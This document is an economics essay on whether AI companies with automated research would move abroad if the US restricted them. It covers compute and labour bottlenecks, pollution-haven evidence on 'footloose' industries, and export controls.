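If the higher figure is right, an AI-run laboratory could do more than two-fifths of its former research with a tenth of its compute, and a shortage of chips would do much less to stop it from leaving. Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is correct. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training. The version that gives zero seems more suitable for a company that wants to keep building the most capable models, since such a company must test its ideas at nearly full size. The other may suit a company content with small experiments.

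The labour share of 90.5% is also generous, because it assumes that agents can fill in for the people who stay behind. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this kind of assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, and the tasks only people can do hold back the rest.

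Suppose that agents do 90% of the tasks and only people can do the others. If all the agents move but only 5% of the staff do, Tadepalli's formula, with the elasticity between tasks that the paper uses (0.61), gives:

Labour share = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05^−0.64)^−1.56 ≈ 49%

With foreign compute at 10%, this makes no difference, because chips are still the scarcer input. With foreign compute at 60%, the laboratory's capacity falls from 60% to 49%, because people are again the scarcer input. So the scientists' reluctance could still matter in a mostly automated laboratory, but only after the company had solved its chip shortage.

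### What the simple model leaves out

The agents also need chips, so if the foreign site divides its compute between agents and experiments as before, a tenth of the compute can run only a tenth of the agents. The labour share then falls to 9.5%, slightly below the compute share.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists data as another input that could run short, and treats compute for experiments, agents and training as three separate bottlenecks. A foreign site might have plenty of one kind and little of another.

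Because copies can work in both places, the figure of 10% may describe an addition to the company's research, not what remains of it.

Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At this rate, a site with a tenth of the original compute could repeat the original laboratory's training runs about two and a half years later. It would not catch up with competitors, because they would have the better algorithms too. Whitfill and Wu similarly argue that better algorithms do not increase the number of nearly full-size experiments a company can run, because the full-size models grow as well.

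Progress might eventually speed up without any new chips, which would make a small foreign site more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for that to happen, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The recent figure is around 9%, though it has been rising. Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, but assumes that compute for experiments and training does not run short, as it could at a relocated laboratory.

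Finally, the model does not account for displacement. A company might manage to do only 10% of its research abroad while a foreign competitor, with its own staff and chips, took over much more.

### Footloose industries

Economists faced a similar puzzle when studies found little sign that strict American pollution rules had pushed factories abroad, contrary to expectations. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier suspected that averaging across industries obscured the effect, because only some industries are "footloose", meaning able to move easily.

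"Footloose and Pollution-Free" compared the cost of controlling pollution with net imports (imports minus exports, as a share of an industry's shipments) in 382 American manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992. If rules drive production abroad, net imports should rise with these costs. Across all industries, a 20% increase in pollution costs went with an increase of less than 1% in net imports, too small to distinguish from chance.

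Ederington and colleagues then measured three things that keep an industry in place: the cost of transporting its products, the cost of its plants, and the benefits of being near similar firms. The effect of the rules depended heavily on them. (The article's text describes the changes below as decreases in net imports, but its coefficients show increases.)

| Industry | Rise in net imports when pollution costs rise by 1 percentage point | Rise in net imports when pollution costs rise by 10% |
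|---|---|---|
| Hard to move | 0.2 percentage points | 0.4% |
| Typical | 0.96 percentage points | 2% |
| Easy to move | 1.5 percentage points | 3.2% |

Of the three factors, plant costs explained most of the difference, and only they had a statistically significant effect when the researchers tested all three together. Cement and pulp makers need expensive plants, while book and magazine publishers do not. The industries that polluted most also tended to be the hardest to move, so someone who looked only at them might have concluded that strict rules never drive production away.

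Ederington and colleagues write that the same intuition applies to any change in regulation, although they tested it only for pollution. AI-run research looks footloose on two of their measures, because sending a finished model to customers in another country costs almost nothing and agents reduce the need to be near San Francisco's supply of researchers. Plant costs, the measure that mattered most, depend on the project. A company that can rent a few hundred chips has no plant to build and so resembles a publisher, while one that needs its own gigawatt of computing is more like a cement works.

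The largest training runs may be AI's counterpart to the most polluting industries, because governments worry about them most and they are the hardest to move. If a government limited these runs and no company left, it could not conclude that companies would also stay if it limited small automated experiments.

The destination also mattered. American pollution rules raised net imports from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but had no significant effect on trade with its other members. One explanation Ederington and colleagues suggest is that firms may expect rich countries' rules to converge, which would make moving between them pointless. An AI company might likewise hesitate to build in Canada if it expected Canada to copy the American restriction within a few years.

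The study is a limited guide to whether research would relocate. Net imports rise both when an American firm moves its factory to Mexico and when a Mexican firm takes an American firm's customers, so the figures don't separate relocation from sales lost to foreign competitors. *Pollution Havens* (2022) notes that studies of this kind do not consider how and where American policy changes foreign production. Pollution controls also cost the average industry only about 1% of what it spent on materials, a much weaker reason to leave than a ban.

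### Which comparisons still count

Automation weakens historical comparisons with work that stayed in place because its workers did. It has little effect on comparisons with work held in place by equipment, capital or customers, and it increases the relevance of cases in which the equipment could be moved.

| Effect of automation | Comparison | What the comparison rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Loses force | Stem cell scientists who stayed in the United States | Emigration |
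| Loses force | Top inventors who stayed despite high taxes | Emigration |
| Loses force | Covid-19 vaccines approved first in Russia and China | Where the experts live |
| Keeps force | Pollution rules for cement and pulp | Expensive plants |
| Keeps force | Car makers that meet emission standards | Access to customers |
| Gains force | Bitcoin miners who left China | Machines that work anywhere |
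| Gains force | Chinese developers who trained models in Malaysia | Rented chips |

The vaccine case comes from *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, which argues that existing institutions can hold back technologies for a long time. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but the vaccines were less effective. The essay attributes this to the West still having the best medical research. A country with looser rules could not easily import that expertise, but if most of an AI laboratory's expertise is in its model weights, such a country could acquire it by copying a file, with the company's help or by theft.

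The stem cell case is still good evidence that a ban can reduce research in one country while others take it up, because Germany's low share of the research and Singapore's high share did not depend on whether any scientists moved. However, the scientists' reluctance to emigrate provides little evidence about whether AI agents would relocate.

Comparisons based on customers hold only if the law restricts what can be sold to them. Car makers obey emission standards because they cannot sell cars that break them. The size of the American market would give an AI company a similar reason to comply only if the restriction also covered sales of the resulting models.

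Capital also still discourages companies from moving. Leicht argued that Anthropic would not leave while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, because it would have had to start again on a foreign exchange with less money available. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues, so that reason no longer applies. But its shareholders could lose a great deal if the government punished it for leaving.

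### How each side can reply

Those who expect little flight can defend their prediction without the argument from emigration. Automation moves research out of people's heads and into files and chips, whose export a government can forbid. If the US government used that power, as Woodruff expects in an essay for Redwood Research, the prediction based on history would be roughly right, but because of export controls rather than past patterns of emigration. This argument applies better to a whole company than to a small project.

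Those who expect more flight can reply that scientists who refused to move could not be copied, whereas a company with a few years' warning can buy chips and put them wherever it likes. In the invented example, raising foreign compute from 10% to 60% did not increase the human laboratory's capacity but multiplied the automated one's by six. Leicht thinks nobody could attract a whole laboratory now, but considers it achievable and desirable to have a sizeable minority of American developers' compute in allied democracies. To bring it there, Leicht proposes government contracts, tax breaks, faster permits and exemptions from copyright law. Data centres built that way would still need American permission to replace their chips.
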